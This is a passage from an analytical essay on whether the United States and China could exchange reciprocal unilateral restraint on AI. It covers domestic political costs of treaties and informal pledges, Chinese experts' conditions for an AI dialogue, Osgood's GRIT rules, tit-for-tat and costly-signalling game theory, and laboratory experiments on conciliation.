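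Voters usually pay less attention. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding from December 2010, just before the Senate voted on New START, that most Americans supported the treaty but 83 per cent had heard little or nothing about it. AI may attract more interest. ABC News reported that public concern about a possible catastrophe had been growing before the September summit. A president could therefore benefit from being seen to deal with the danger, though people who fear AI may still distrust an agreement with China.

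### What Beijing is unwilling to sign

After the Beijing summit in May, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an AI dialogue. The newsletter aisafetychina collected Chinese reactions in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The scholars it quotes do not speak for the government. They set strict conditions, even though people who write about cooperation for foreign readers probably favour it more than China's security services do.

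Cai Cuihong of Fudan University put reciprocity first. She was open to the two countries exchanging safety-incident reports, model evaluation methods and experience of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. But she said China would not accept a passive role in frameworks for assessing risk or reviewing technology "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or the movement of researchers.

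A joint text would need shared definitions, and much of the work on testing frontier models has been done by American laboratories and government institutes. If negotiators started from American methods, Chinese companies might have to meet standards that their American competitors had helped to write. A Chinese official who signed such a text for good technical reasons could still appear to have submitted to American supervision. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggested narrower work, including scenario exercises that the two countries could run jointly or in parallel.

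In nuclear diplomacy, Chinese officials have long argued that transparency hurts a weaker state more, because that state relies partly on its opponent's uncertainty about what it has. The same argument applies to AI. A Chinese developer that disclosed its test results might reveal how far behind it was, or which chips it had used, and American officials could use the information about chips to tighten export controls. American officials have comparable fears about revealing their country's lead, but China has no similar control over the chips that American companies need.

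Suspicion of American motives also affects how Beijing receives safety warnings. In the DigiChina forum, Lizzi Lee described the Chinese response to Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic released only to selected users because it could carry out cyberattacks. Chinese officials first treated the claims about Mythos as hype or as a pretext for denying China access. They later worried that American companies would have powerful cyber tools while Chinese telecommunications and logistics systems remained exposed. According to Lee, this worry gave Beijing a real reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication.

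Lee also identified a division inside the Chinese government. Officials concerned with economic development want companies to have American chips, while security hawks accept them only temporarily, until Chinese chips can replace them. Beijing slowed purchases of the H200 after Washington approved them. If the hawks resist buying American chips, they're likely to object more strongly to American inspection of Chinese models.

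Chinese scholars writing about the dialogue repeatedly express resentment of export controls. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) complained in September that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and controls. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, Bessent had raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism". Xiao asked both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a session of the dialogue. She also criticised Beijing, saying it had not yet published a clear agenda and had left Washington to shape much of the discussion.

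Disputes over Taiwan can halt US–China talks on unrelated subjects. On July 17, 2024, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China had put off a new round of consultations with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation. The two governments had held one round, in Washington in November 2023. Lin blamed continued American arms sales to Taiwan, which China regards as its territory, and said Washington would have to respect China's core interests if it wanted the talks to continue. China gave up little, because the consultations had produced no agreement. A Chinese leader who continued security talks after a large arms sale could look indifferent to Taiwan. A treaty would make this problem worse, because it would commit China to regular meetings that it might then be expected to boycott.

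### How the Chinese public judges restraint

Experiments suggest that Chinese leaders can lose public approval by breaking their word, even though they do not need to win elections. For *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, varying what the government had said and measuring how much respondents approved of its performance. One experiment presented a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded respondents of recent events.

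Respondents disapproved more when the government explicitly threatened force and then did nothing, but they approved of vague threats that it didn't carry out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint as the way to succeed later, and when it invoked the injustices China had suffered from foreign powers. Leaders therefore have some room to hold back if they justify it in these ways.

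In experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, Li and Chen (2018) found that empty commitments as well as empty threats drew substantial disapproval of the government, because respondents worried about China's international reputation. For AI, this favours vague wording. If Xi announced that no Chinese weapon would select its own targets, a single report of such a weapon could embarrass him at home. A statement that AI should remain under human control carries much less risk, and Chinese officials have so far preferred such statements.

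In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. They found that leaders could back down with less public hostility by accepting United Nations mediation, invoking China's peaceful identity, stressing the economic costs of war or threatening Japan with economic sanctions. But American military threats could make respondents more hostile and de-escalation harder.

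China's insistence on a UN role in AI governance may therefore be useful at home as well as abroad, because a concession made through the UN does not look like one made to Washington. American pressure might make concessions harder to defend at home. But the experiment involved military threats rather than chip controls, and all of these studies concerned crises over territory or war. Most people care much less about model testing than about disputed islands, so the government probably has more freedom on AI than the results imply.

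### Is an informal commitment cheaper?

Two leaders can avoid a Senate vote and a shared signature by issuing parallel statements instead of a formal agreement. They may still suffer politically, because some of the damage comes from conciliation itself. The best evidence for this concerns China.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the saying that only Nixon, a fierce anti-communist, could go to China. In an account for general readers, Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe an experiment they ran in April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens. Respondents read about a fictional president in 2027 and a tense dispute with China in the Arctic. They were randomly assigned to read that he was known as either a hawk or a dove. Half were then told that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises, and the other half that he had changed nothing.

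Conciliation raised disapproval of the dovish president by 35 percentage points and of the hawkish president by 12. The president in the scenario signed no treaty and asked Congress for nothing, so even an informal, unilateral step that China was free to answer or ignore can lose a president support. Because the experiment had no version in which he signed an agreement, it cannot show whether a formal deal would have lost him more.

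Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost approval, the dove more than the hawk. If China responded in a friendly way, the dove still lost approval but the hawk gained it, the only gain in the experiment. A hawk who makes an informal gesture therefore has a strong interest in a visible Chinese response. A parallel statement from Beijing can provide one the same day, while a president who acts first is open to criticism until China responds. Trump's reputation as a hawk suits this approach, although respondents may react differently to limits on AI than to troops leaving the Arctic.

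In Kreps and colleagues' account, President Carter's restraint without a treaty helped make a later treaty harder to defend at home. In 1977 he cancelled the B-1 bomber without asking Moscow for anything in return. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, called the decision "politically costly" because critics took it as proof that Carter was soft on defence and practised "unilateral" arms control. When Carter brought SALT II to the Senate two years later, opponents argued that it would worsen imbalances he had already created.

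A president who avoids ratification also loses a chance to reassure people. The bargaining that made New START so hard to ratify produced public endorsements from defence experts, former Republican secretaries of state and a senior general. Publishing a readout involves no comparable process for showing that independent experts found the deal safe. If the deal runs into trouble later, the senators who might have defended it have no stake in it.

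Opponents can also attack an informal text for being informal. The 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme was a set of political commitments. Obama never submitted it as a treaty, which would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate. While negotiations continued, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke a deal made by the executive alone. Congress then passed a law that gave it time to review the agreement, and critics denounced what they called secret side deals between Iran and international inspectors. Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

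An AI understanding with China would be open to the same attack. If the two presidents announced only a general principle and left the details to officials, critics could suspect hidden concessions, and committee leaders can now ask to see some non-binding texts. Publishing everything would answer the charge of secrecy, but critics might then complain that Trump had limited American companies in exchange for an unenforceable Chinese promise. The House chairs' language about stolen intelligence would fit that complaint well.

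Trump has also shown how quickly a president can undo his predecessor's AI policy. Biden signed an executive order in October 2023 directing agencies, among other things, to lead efforts on international frameworks for managing AI risks. Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, point out that agencies had already completed most of the tasks in the order, so some of its effects outlasted it. Ongoing restraint is more vulnerable than a finished task because its effect ends when a government abandons it.

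Ratification does not fully protect an agreement either. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later. But he had to give Moscow six months' notice and defend the decision publicly, whereas a president can abandon a parallel statement by no longer repeating it.

This uncertainty is a bigger problem for Beijing. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit and could still be in office after that. Chinese officials considering a concession in return for an American statement must allow for the possibility that the statement will lapse first. They therefore have good reason to offer less for it, or to withhold the forms of restraint that would be hardest to reverse.

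## How are reciprocal unilateral measures meant to work?

Reciprocal unilateral measures suit governments that doubt each other's promises, because neither has to rely on the other's word. The psychologist Charles Osgood devised GRIT (Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction) for this situation during the Cold War. Game theorists later worked out when a state benefits from reciprocating restraint and how much it can learn from a rival's gesture. Some of their results conflict with Osgood's advice, mainly on how small the first steps can be and how long a state should continue if its rival doesn't reciprocate.

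### Osgood's arms race in reverse

Osgood published an early version of his argument in a 1959 article, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism*, and followed it with a book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). His model was the arms race, in which each government had taken steps without negotiation and the other had responded. At a Harvard meeting in October 1961, he said that every Cold War move produced a military reaction and "a psychological mirror image", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). Since both sides readily copied hostile moves, he thought they might also copy peaceful ones. Earlier that year, Moscow had made a conciliatory gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane, and Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights were over. Osgood saw a marked change afterwards in how each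 country's press portrayed the other.

Osgood also had a psychological reason for acting before negotiating. In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), he argued that people under heavy stress fall back on their strongest habits and see fewer alternatives, just when they most need new ideas. They also judge an act by who commits it. They accept their own government sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border, but are outraged when the enemy does the same. Negotiators in this state will probably treat each other's proposals as tricks, so Osgood wanted governments to lower the tension first, through actions.

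In his 1961 talk he defined a unilateral initiative as an activity that is peaceful in itself and "offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". Such an initiative could be military, cultural, economic or diplomatic. A state might withdraw from some of its foreign bases, or convert its early-warning system to work in both directions, which would show that it did not intend to strike first.

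Osgood noticed that the initials of the plan's long name spelled GRIT while he was doodling at a conference. His 1983 essay gives ten rules:

| Rule | Osgood's reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep the capacity for unacceptable nuclear retaliation | A secure deterrent gives a state a base from which to take limited risks |
| 2. Keep the capacity to meet conventional attack with an "appropriately graded" response | Conventional forces are the front line of deterrence |
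| 3. Match the risk of each step to what the rival has returned | Steps grow if the rival answers and stay about the same size if it does not |
| 4. Vary the field and the place | The state does not weaken itself in any one area, and the rival does not feel cornered |
| 5. Make the intention to reduce tension plain | Threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility |
| 6. Announce each step in advance, as part of a deliberate policy | Surprises can be destabilising, and the announcement shapes how the rival interprets the step |
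| 7. Invite an answer without specifying it exactly | A precise demand carries an implied threat |
| 8. Carry out each step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing | This is the best evidence of sincerity |
| 9. Continue for a considerable period, even without an answer | Pressure to respond builds up with each completed step |
| 10. Make each step unambiguous and easy to verify | Hostile states are suspicious and secretive, and even actions are open to misreading |

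According to extracts in the magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), Osgood's 1962 book includes a rule missing from this list, that the opponent should be unable to predict the field, place or timing of a step until the state announces it. In the extracts, Osgood also tells governments to carry on despite events elsewhere that raise tension, and he compares the process to courtship rather than marriage because each side moves separately while watching the other.

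Accounts of GRIT often add that a state should match a rival's escalation without exceeding it. Osgood's second rule, on graded responses, comes closest to this. The idea fits the rest of the plan, because ignoring an attack would weaken the state's deterrent, and retaliating more harshly would undermine its conciliatory message.

GRIT gives a rival more time to respond than an ordinary conditional offer, such as a test suspension that a government will renew only if its rival stops testing too. Under Osgood's approach, the government would continue for some time even if the rival did not reciprocate, and the rival's response would determine only the size of the next step. Osgood would also have objected to the explicit condition, because he believed that reciprocating voluntarily does more than anything else to make a rival conciliatory.

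The fifth rule would be especially hard for Washington and Beijing to follow. Osgood wanted a complete change of basic policy, clearly signalled at the start and tightly controlled, so that no hostile act in one field would discredit a peaceful step in another. He thought governments had managed something like this only once, in Kennedy's exchanges with Moscow in 1963. Under this rule the United States could not offer restraint on AI while tightening chip controls, and China could not do so while staging large exercises around Taiwan. Xiao makes a similar but much more modest request, that both governments avoid new restrictions just before a session of the AI Dialogue.

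### When it pays to return restraint

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, examined a stricter form of reciprocity. A player using tit for tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod studied this strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In arms control, to cooperate is to show restraint. The first number in each cell is the state's payoff and the second is its rival's:

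| | Rival shows restraint | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **State shows restraint** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State does not** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The state scores more by refusing restraint whatever the rival does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the rival shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival refuses. The rival is in the same position, so two players who meet only once will both refuse and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. The same happens over several rounds if they know which will be the last. Neither has any reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has any reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first.

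Players can do better if they expect to meet again and don't know which meeting will be the last. Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the game repeatedly against one another. Tit for tat, submitted by the mathematician Anatol Rapoport, finished ahead of 13 other entries. Axelrod published an analysis of the results and then held a second tournament with 62 entries from six countries, which tit for tat also won. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties: it never defects first, it retaliates immediately, it forgives after retaliating once, and its pattern is easy for other players to recognise.

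None of this works unless the players care enough about the future. Axelrod used a discount factor, w, for the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It is lower if players are impatient or think the relationship may end. Against a tit-for-tat player, permanent restraint is worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + w / (1 − w). Restraint is at least as good if w is 1/2 or more. But a player can gain more by alternating between defecting and cooperating, which brings 5, then 0, then 5 again, for a total of 5 / (1 − w²). With these payoffs, restraint is at least as good as alternating only if w is 2/3 or more, meaning that the next round counts for at least two thirds as much as the present one.

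This gives governments a reason to keep the rounds short. Suppose relations between two governments have a 50% chance of collapsing each year, which would end the exchange. If they renew their restraint once a year, w is at most 0.5, and a government does better by cheating. If they renew it every month, the same yearly risk gives a w of about 0.94, because the relationship is very likely to survive until the next decision. For this reason, Axelrod recommended making interactions more durable and more frequent.

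The threshold rises with the payoff for defecting against a cooperative rival. If that payoff is 5.5 instead of 5, w must be at least 0.83. Trump said in September that whoever wins with AI wins. A government that believes this will expect a huge gain from pulling ahead and few later rounds in which its rival could retaliate, so a promise of reciprocity would have little influence on it, even with perfect monitoring. A government that expects the competition to last for decades has much more reason to hold back.

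The model also works only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to an unrestrained contest, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, Matthew Evangelista tested tit for tat and GRIT against talks in which Washington and Moscow had nearly agreed on the main terms of a treaty by May 1955. The talks failed, and declassified documents indicate that the United States did not want an agreement at the time, so the two governments were not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

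### How one misread move starts a feud

Tit for tat performs badly when players make mistakes. Suppose two governments using it have shown restraint for years, and the first wrongly concludes that the second has cheated. The first retaliates in the next round, while the second, which has seen only restraint, continues to cooperate. In the following round, the second copies the retaliation and the first returns to restraint. They keep swapping roles, each getting 5 in one round and 0 in the next, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3.

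A second mistake may end the feud or lead both governments to defect at the same time and get 1 each. If mistakes keep happening, even rarely, the pair will eventually spend a quarter of its time in each of the four cells of the table. The average payoff is then 2.25, the same as if each government chose by tossing a coin.

Deliberate cheating can start the same kind of feud. One program in Axelrod's first tournament, JOSS, played tit for tat but defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated. In a 200-move game against tit for tat, JOSS first did this on the sixth move, and the two programs then took turns defecting. After JOSS did it again on the 25th move, both defected for the rest of the game. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, whereas steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

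Players can limit the damage by letting some apparent defections pass, but forgiving too many invites exploitation. Suppose a player forgives a randomly chosen share g of defections, and the future counts almost as much as the present. A rival who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 in the rounds when it defects. In the rounds when it cooperates, it gets 3 if the player has forgiven its last defection and 0 if not, or 3g on average. Its average over two rounds is (5 + 3g) / 2, which is more than the 3 it would get from steady cooperation only if g is above 1/3.

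Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 that tit for tat does not finally prevail in a world with random errors or imperfect communication, according to Patrick Grim's *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996). In their simulations, a more generous version that forgave about one defection in three prevailed instead. If both players forgive a third of defections, a false alarm leads to two retaliatory moves on average before one of them lets the matter drop.

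A player can safely forgive a smaller share of defections when the relationship is less secure. The share is only about a quarter if w is 0.9, and zero if w is 2/3. Governments that expect their exchange to collapse soon are therefore the least able to overlook a suspected violation.

Forgiveness also works better when the other side can't predict it. Tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two consecutive defections, would have won Axelrod's first tournament if anyone had entered it. It came 24th in the second, where a program called TESTER exploited it by never defecting twice in a row. A government that promised to ignore every first violation could expect its rival to exploit that promise in the same way.

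Contrition is another remedy when a player knows the mistake was its own. The player accepts retaliation for its accidental defection and does not strike back. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players who have not adapted to errors, but that contrition restores cooperation faster with players who have. If a Chinese or American drone crossed a boundary because its software failed, its government could admit the fault through the incident channel and tolerate a limited response. Contrition would not help if the other government had only imagined the violation, because neither side would believe it was at fault. One of them would then have to be generous, or both would need better monitoring.

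### What a gesture reveals

Players in Axelrod's game know each other's payoffs, but governments have to guess. Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, built his theory of reassurance around this uncertainty in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his account, a state is trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, and trust is the probability that a government assigns to its rival being trustworthy.

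Two well-meaning states can fail to cooperate because they trust each other too little. Suppose a trustworthy state values mutual restraint at 4, refusing while its rival holds back at 3, mutual refusal at 1, and holding back alone at 0. If a trustworthy rival would hold back and an untrustworthy one would refuse, holding back is worthwhile for this state only when it puts the probability that its rival is trustworthy at 0.5 or higher. Two trustworthy states that each put this probability at 0.3 will both refuse, and each will take the other's refusal as confirmation of its fears.

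A gesture can raise trust only if a hostile state would be less likely to make it. Suppose a government starts with trust of 0.3. It thinks that a trustworthy rival would make a certain gesture with probability 0.8 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.2. If the rival makes the gesture, Bayes' rule gives the new level of trust:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Trust is now above the threshold, so the government can risk showing restraint. If the rival does not make the gesture, trust falls to 0.06 / 0.62, or about 0.10, so a state that ignores an invitation also reveals something about its intentions.

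Now suppose the gesture requires no sacrifice, and both kinds of state would make it with probability 0.8. Trust after the gesture is then 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56) = 0.3, the same as before. A general statement that AI should stay under human control is close to this case, since a government that planned to automate its weapons would lose very little by issuing it. A precise promise is somewhat more informative if the public punishes leaders for breaking it, as the Chinese survey experiments suggest it does.

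A gesture is a costly signal only if a hostile state would find it too damaging to imitate. Scrapping obsolete missiles may be expensive, but a hostile state could do it without weakening itself. Withdrawing the forces a state would need for a surprise attack is far more convincing. Yet the gesture must also be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk making it to a rival that may prove hostile.

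This makes Osgood's small opening steps look less useful. Suppose a trustworthy state would take a minor step with probability 0.9 and a hostile one with probability 0.7. One such step raises trust from 0.3 to only about 0.36. Trust would pass 0.63 only after six steps, even if each provided fresh evidence. A hostile state that planned to deceive its rival would take all six, so the later ones might add no evidence.

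In *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations* (2025), Carla Freeman nevertheless recommends that the two governments begin with easy steps. Washington could restate its commitment to a peaceful resolution between China and Taiwan, and make surveillance flights and naval transits more routine. Beijing could show more willingness to use military communication channels. She expects such steps to make more difficult ones possible, with the stronger country typically moving first. Most of the low- and moderate-cost actions on her lists require little more than statements by leaders, which on Kydd's reasoning would change few minds. Some would still be worthwhile, because predictable flights and working hotlines make each side less likely to misread the other's moves, whatever it thinks of the other's intentions.

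Freeman thought an American attempt to negotiate an agreement on military AI would carry high political risk, because both parties in Congress support export controls and critics would accuse the administration of going soft on Xi. She thought a similar Chinese effort to develop guidelines would carry little risk for Beijing. The American offer would therefore probably be more informative, since a president with no interest in restraint would be unlikely to risk that criticism.

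Leaders who choose an informal measure to protect their support at home can still lose some of it. In Mattes and Weeks's experiment, conciliation reduced approval of the president even though he had signed no agreement. That loss gives a foreign government some reason to think his conciliation is sincere.

### Bargaining through conduct alone

In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), George Downs and David Rocke examined how a state tries to influence a rival's choices through its own behaviour, without announcements or diplomatic exchanges. A country might, for instance, slow production of a weapon and wait to see whether its rival does the same. Downs and Rocke emphasised how uncertain each side is about the other's preferences and actions. The rival may miss the slowdown or attribute it to a budget cut. If the rival does slow its own production, the first country has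 to decide whether this was a response or a coincidence.

The size of the step also matters. Suppose a country's yearly output of a missile varies between 90 and 110 for ordinary industrial reasons. Nobody abroad would recognise a deliberate cut from 100 to 95 as a message. A cut to 50 would be hard to miss, but it would leave the country much more exposed if its rival did nothing.

Osgood insisted that a state announce each step and its purpose in advance because doing so removes much of this ambiguity. If China quietly held back a powerful open-weight model, American officials might suspect a chip shortage or a failed training run, and they would have no particular reason to respond. If Beijing said it was delaying the model because of the danger of cyberattacks, they would at least know what it wanted them to consider. But an announcement also alerts opponents at home, whereas a government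 can adjust or abandon an unannounced measure before they notice it.

### When the rival pockets the concession

The main objection to GRIT is that a rival will accept each concession and give nothing back. This is a serious worry under Axelrod's payoffs, where a state that holds back alone gets 0, instead of the 1 it would get if neither side held back, and its rival gets 5. If the rival expects this to continue, it has no reason to settle for the 3 it would get from mutual restraint. Osgood's ninth rule prolongs the rival's advantage, whereas tit for tat ends it after one round.

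Osgood answered that every policy in the nuclear age carries risk, including doing nothing, and that with GRIT the risk "comes in small packages". A state that keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces can survive a rival exploiting several minor steps. The steps don't grow until the rival reciprocates, so a rival that accepts the small ones without reciprocating forgoes the larger ones.

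Whether this incentive is enough depends on how much larger the later steps are. Compared with mutual refusal, exploiting a step earns the rival 4 extra points, while mutual restraint earns it 2. If the payoffs grow in proportion to the size of the step, the rival gains more by reciprocating once the later steps are more than twice as large as the early ones, provided it believes the later steps will follow. The first state loses 1 point for every small step that goes unanswered. Leaving discounting aside, it would recover the loss from four such steps in two rounds of mutual restraint at the same scale. That is a reasonable gamble only if the rival may be persuadable.

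Osgood's answer is more convincing for steps a state can reverse. A government can resume tests or send troops back to a base, but it cannot recover the months its AI laboratories lost during a pause or take back a testing method it has disclosed. Small steps are also harder to identify in AI. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can tolerate a few extra enemy missiles, but nobody knows how far a country could fall behind in AI before its security suffered.

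In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz sympathised with the strategy but made a different criticism, that its supporters simply assumed Moscow would be willing and able to follow an American lead. He thought ideological competition had become useful to the American political system, and probably to the Soviet one. Workers in arms factories depended on that competition for their livelihoods, so a peaceful initiative might frighten them more than the arms race did.

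Horowitz's point applies to politics in the rival state as much as in the state that moves first. A leader who wants to reciprocate may have to overcome officials and companies that benefit from the contest. Repeated foreign restraint might help the leader by showing that the other side is serious, but opponents could cite it as proof that pressure works and argue for more pressure.

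## Do experiments and event records show that restraint is returned?

GRIT works only if the rival eventually responds, and Horowitz complained that its supporters assumed the rival would. Psychologists have tested this assumption by having people play arms-race games for money, and political scientists by coding decades of news reports about what governments did to each other. In the laboratory, people often return restraint, particularly when a partner announces it and follows through. Governments also tend to respond in kind, but it is much harder to show that one side's gesture caused the other's.

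### Missiles and factories

For an early experiment, Pilisuk, Potter and colleagues (1965), in *War Hawks and Peace Doves*, paired 128 male college students who did not know each other. Each student had 20 tokens, all of which started as weapons. In each of 55 rounds he chose how many to convert into factories. He could not see or speak to his partner, but after each round he learned what the partner had chosen. If he converted *a* tokens and his partner converted *b*, he earned

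2b − a

Each conversion therefore lowered a player's payoff by one unit and raised his partner's by two. If both players converted all their missiles, each earned 20 units, and if neither converted any, both earned nothing. If one player converted all his missiles and the other converted none, the first lost 20 units and the second gained 40. Players could begin with a small concession, as Osgood advised, which the players in Axelrod's tournaments could not do.

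By the last five rounds, 26 of the 64 pairs had settled into almost complete disarmament and 17 into almost none. The other 21 had done neither. Half of the pairs had tokens with pictures of missiles and factories and half had plain white and blue ones, but this made no difference to how many ended up cooperating. The students' attitudes also mattered little. One active supporter of disarmament repeatedly rearmed at his partner's expense because he found the chance of a big win too tempting.

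The early rounds offer some evidence that moving first helps. In 14 pairs, one player but not the other converted more than half of his tokens during the first five rounds. Ten of those pairs ended up cooperating, compared with 16 of the other 50. But Pilisuk and colleagues concluded that a unilateral initiative leads to lasting cooperation only if the other player reciprocates quickly. In many of the pairs that never settled, one player was still making gestures alone in rounds six to ten. In the pairs that ended in conflict, players whose early gestures had brought no response mostly stopped making them.

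This seems to be only weak evidence against Osgood's advice to continue for a considerable period without an answer, because the students chose their own strategies, and those who went on making gestures alone were the ones with unresponsive partners. To find out whether persistence works, an experimenter would have to control one player's moves and vary how long that player persisted.

One student's comment suggests why Osgood wanted governments to explain their steps. The student at first thought his partner was "stupid letting me win like that", and only later realised that the partner was trying to get them both to build factories.

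Pairs were also more likely to end up cooperating if they began with a slower version of the game, in which each player set his tokens in 20 small moves and his partner saw only the final position. The small moves therefore could not have reassured the partner. Pilisuk and colleagues suspected that the slower pace gave players time to reconsider what the game was about, so some of the benefit of gradual steps may come from the extra time to think.

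### When the partner announces its restraint

In *Conciliation with Simultaneous or Sequential Interaction* (Lindskold, 1979), 96 subjects, half of them women, played 30 rounds against a simulated partner. The partner cooperated half the time in the first ten rounds and always in the last ten. In the middle ten, it continued to cooperate half the time with the control group. With the GRIT group, it announced a conciliatory strategy and carried it out, with some retaliation when subjects exploited it.

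Lindskold also had some subjects choose before the partner, some at the same time, and some afterwards, when they could exploit a cooperative move without risk. The GRIT group cooperated more than the control group in all three arrangements. This result is encouraging for reciprocal unilateral measures, because a government that delays an AI model before its rival has promised anything is exposed in the same way as Lindskold's partner was when it moved first.

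The GRIT group also remained more cooperative in the last ten rounds, although by then the partner was treating both groups identically and had stopped retaliating. Subjects seem to have interpreted the same generosity differently depending on whether they had earlier seen the partner keep a promise or behave erratically.

The experiment combined several of Osgood's rules, so it cannot show which of them mattered. The partner announced its intentions, acted on them and gave a measured response to exploitation, while the control partner did none of these. A silent partner playing tit for tat would have been a harder comparison, showing whether the announcements added anything to plain reciprocity.

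Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed laboratory experiments, computer simulations and studies of relations between countries, and found that reciprocity generally works if a state also uses unilateral initiatives to break out of a cycle of competition. Patchen gives initiatives a smaller role than Osgood did, because they only start the cooperation, and after that each side just has to return what it receives.

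### How costly should the first step be?

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) tested Kydd's theory of costly signals with 321 participants, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University. Participants played a two-round game many times, with a new random partner each time.

The experimenters made each player either benign or hostile by changing the payoffs. Players knew their own type but only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. In the second round, a benign player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for refusing when their partner cooperated. For a hostile player, these two payoffs were reversed. A player of either type got nothing for cooperating alone and 33 cents if both refused. The first-round payoffs were between a fifth of these amounts and twice as much.

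When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so a cooperative move was weak evidence that a player was benign. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, benign players made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but most of them were unwilling to take the risk. As the value of the first round rose from 0.2 to 0.4 of the second, hostile players cooperated much less often, while benign players cooperated about as often as before. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round if the first had been moderately important. This supports Kydd's argument over Osgood's preference for very small first steps.

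Initial trust mattered more in the experiment than Kydd expected. Kydd argued that two well-meaning states can always find a gesture that lets them recognise each other, however little they trust each other at first. But when the chance of a benign partner was one in three, 60% to 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate in the second round, even with intermediate stakes. Kydd's theory predicts that all of them would cooperate at some level of stakes in that range. If American and Chinese officials behave like these students, a well-chosen first step will make cooperation more likely but will still fail more often than it succeeds.

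These players had only one chance to make a gesture and no way to explain it. In Lindskold's experiment the partner could make gestures and explain them over ten rounds, which may be why it did better. The two games are too different to be sure, but together they suggest that a government with a suspicious rival should announce its steps and plan more than one.

### What the laboratory leaves out

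These three experiments left many of Osgood's rules untested. He wanted states to vary the field and place of their initiatives, but each game had only one kind of move. He wanted steps that a rival could easily verify, but the players always knew what their partner had done, so the experiments cannot show what happens when one side merely says that it has stopped. None of the players had a secure deterrent to fall back on. The experiments also did not vary the players' relative power, although a concession may look generous from the stronger side and forced from the weaker one. Relative power matters for AI because the United States is ahead, and China may see an American pause differently from how the United States would see a Chinese one.

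The stakes in Pilisuk's experiment were tiny. A pair of students who both disarmed completely in all 55 rounds would have earned $2.20 each, and a student who disarmed alone lost four cents a round. No loss could end the game. Leaders who fear that a rival's lead in AI will be permanent face a risk that none of these students did, and will probably be more cautious about restraint.

A student in an experiment also decides alone, without having to persuade a legislature, a security service or an arms manufacturer before reciprocating. Horowitz's objection concerned these domestic interests, so laboratory experiments have tested GRIT in conditions where it does not apply.

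### Turning news reports into numbers

Political scientists avoid some of these problems by studying what governments have done. They use event data, which coders compile from newspapers and other public sources. For each reported act, a coder records the date, which government acted and which government it was dealing with, then rates the act on a scale from friendly to hostile. The Conflict and Peace Data Bank, which covers about 135 countries, uses a 15-point scale. To calculate one government's "net cooperation" towards another, researchers give each point on the scale a weight, add up the weights of a month's friendly acts and subtract those of the hostile ones.

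Goldstein and Freeman (1990), in *Three-Way Street*, applied three data sets of this kind to relations among the United States, the Soviet Union and China between 1948 and 1989. They used vector autoregression, which estimates how much each government's behaviour depends on its own past behaviour and on that of the others. They found reciprocity among all three countries, and found that relations had improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". They also traced six cooperative initiatives, from a Chinese overture at the Bandung conference in 1955 to two by Mikhail Gorbachev in the 1980s.

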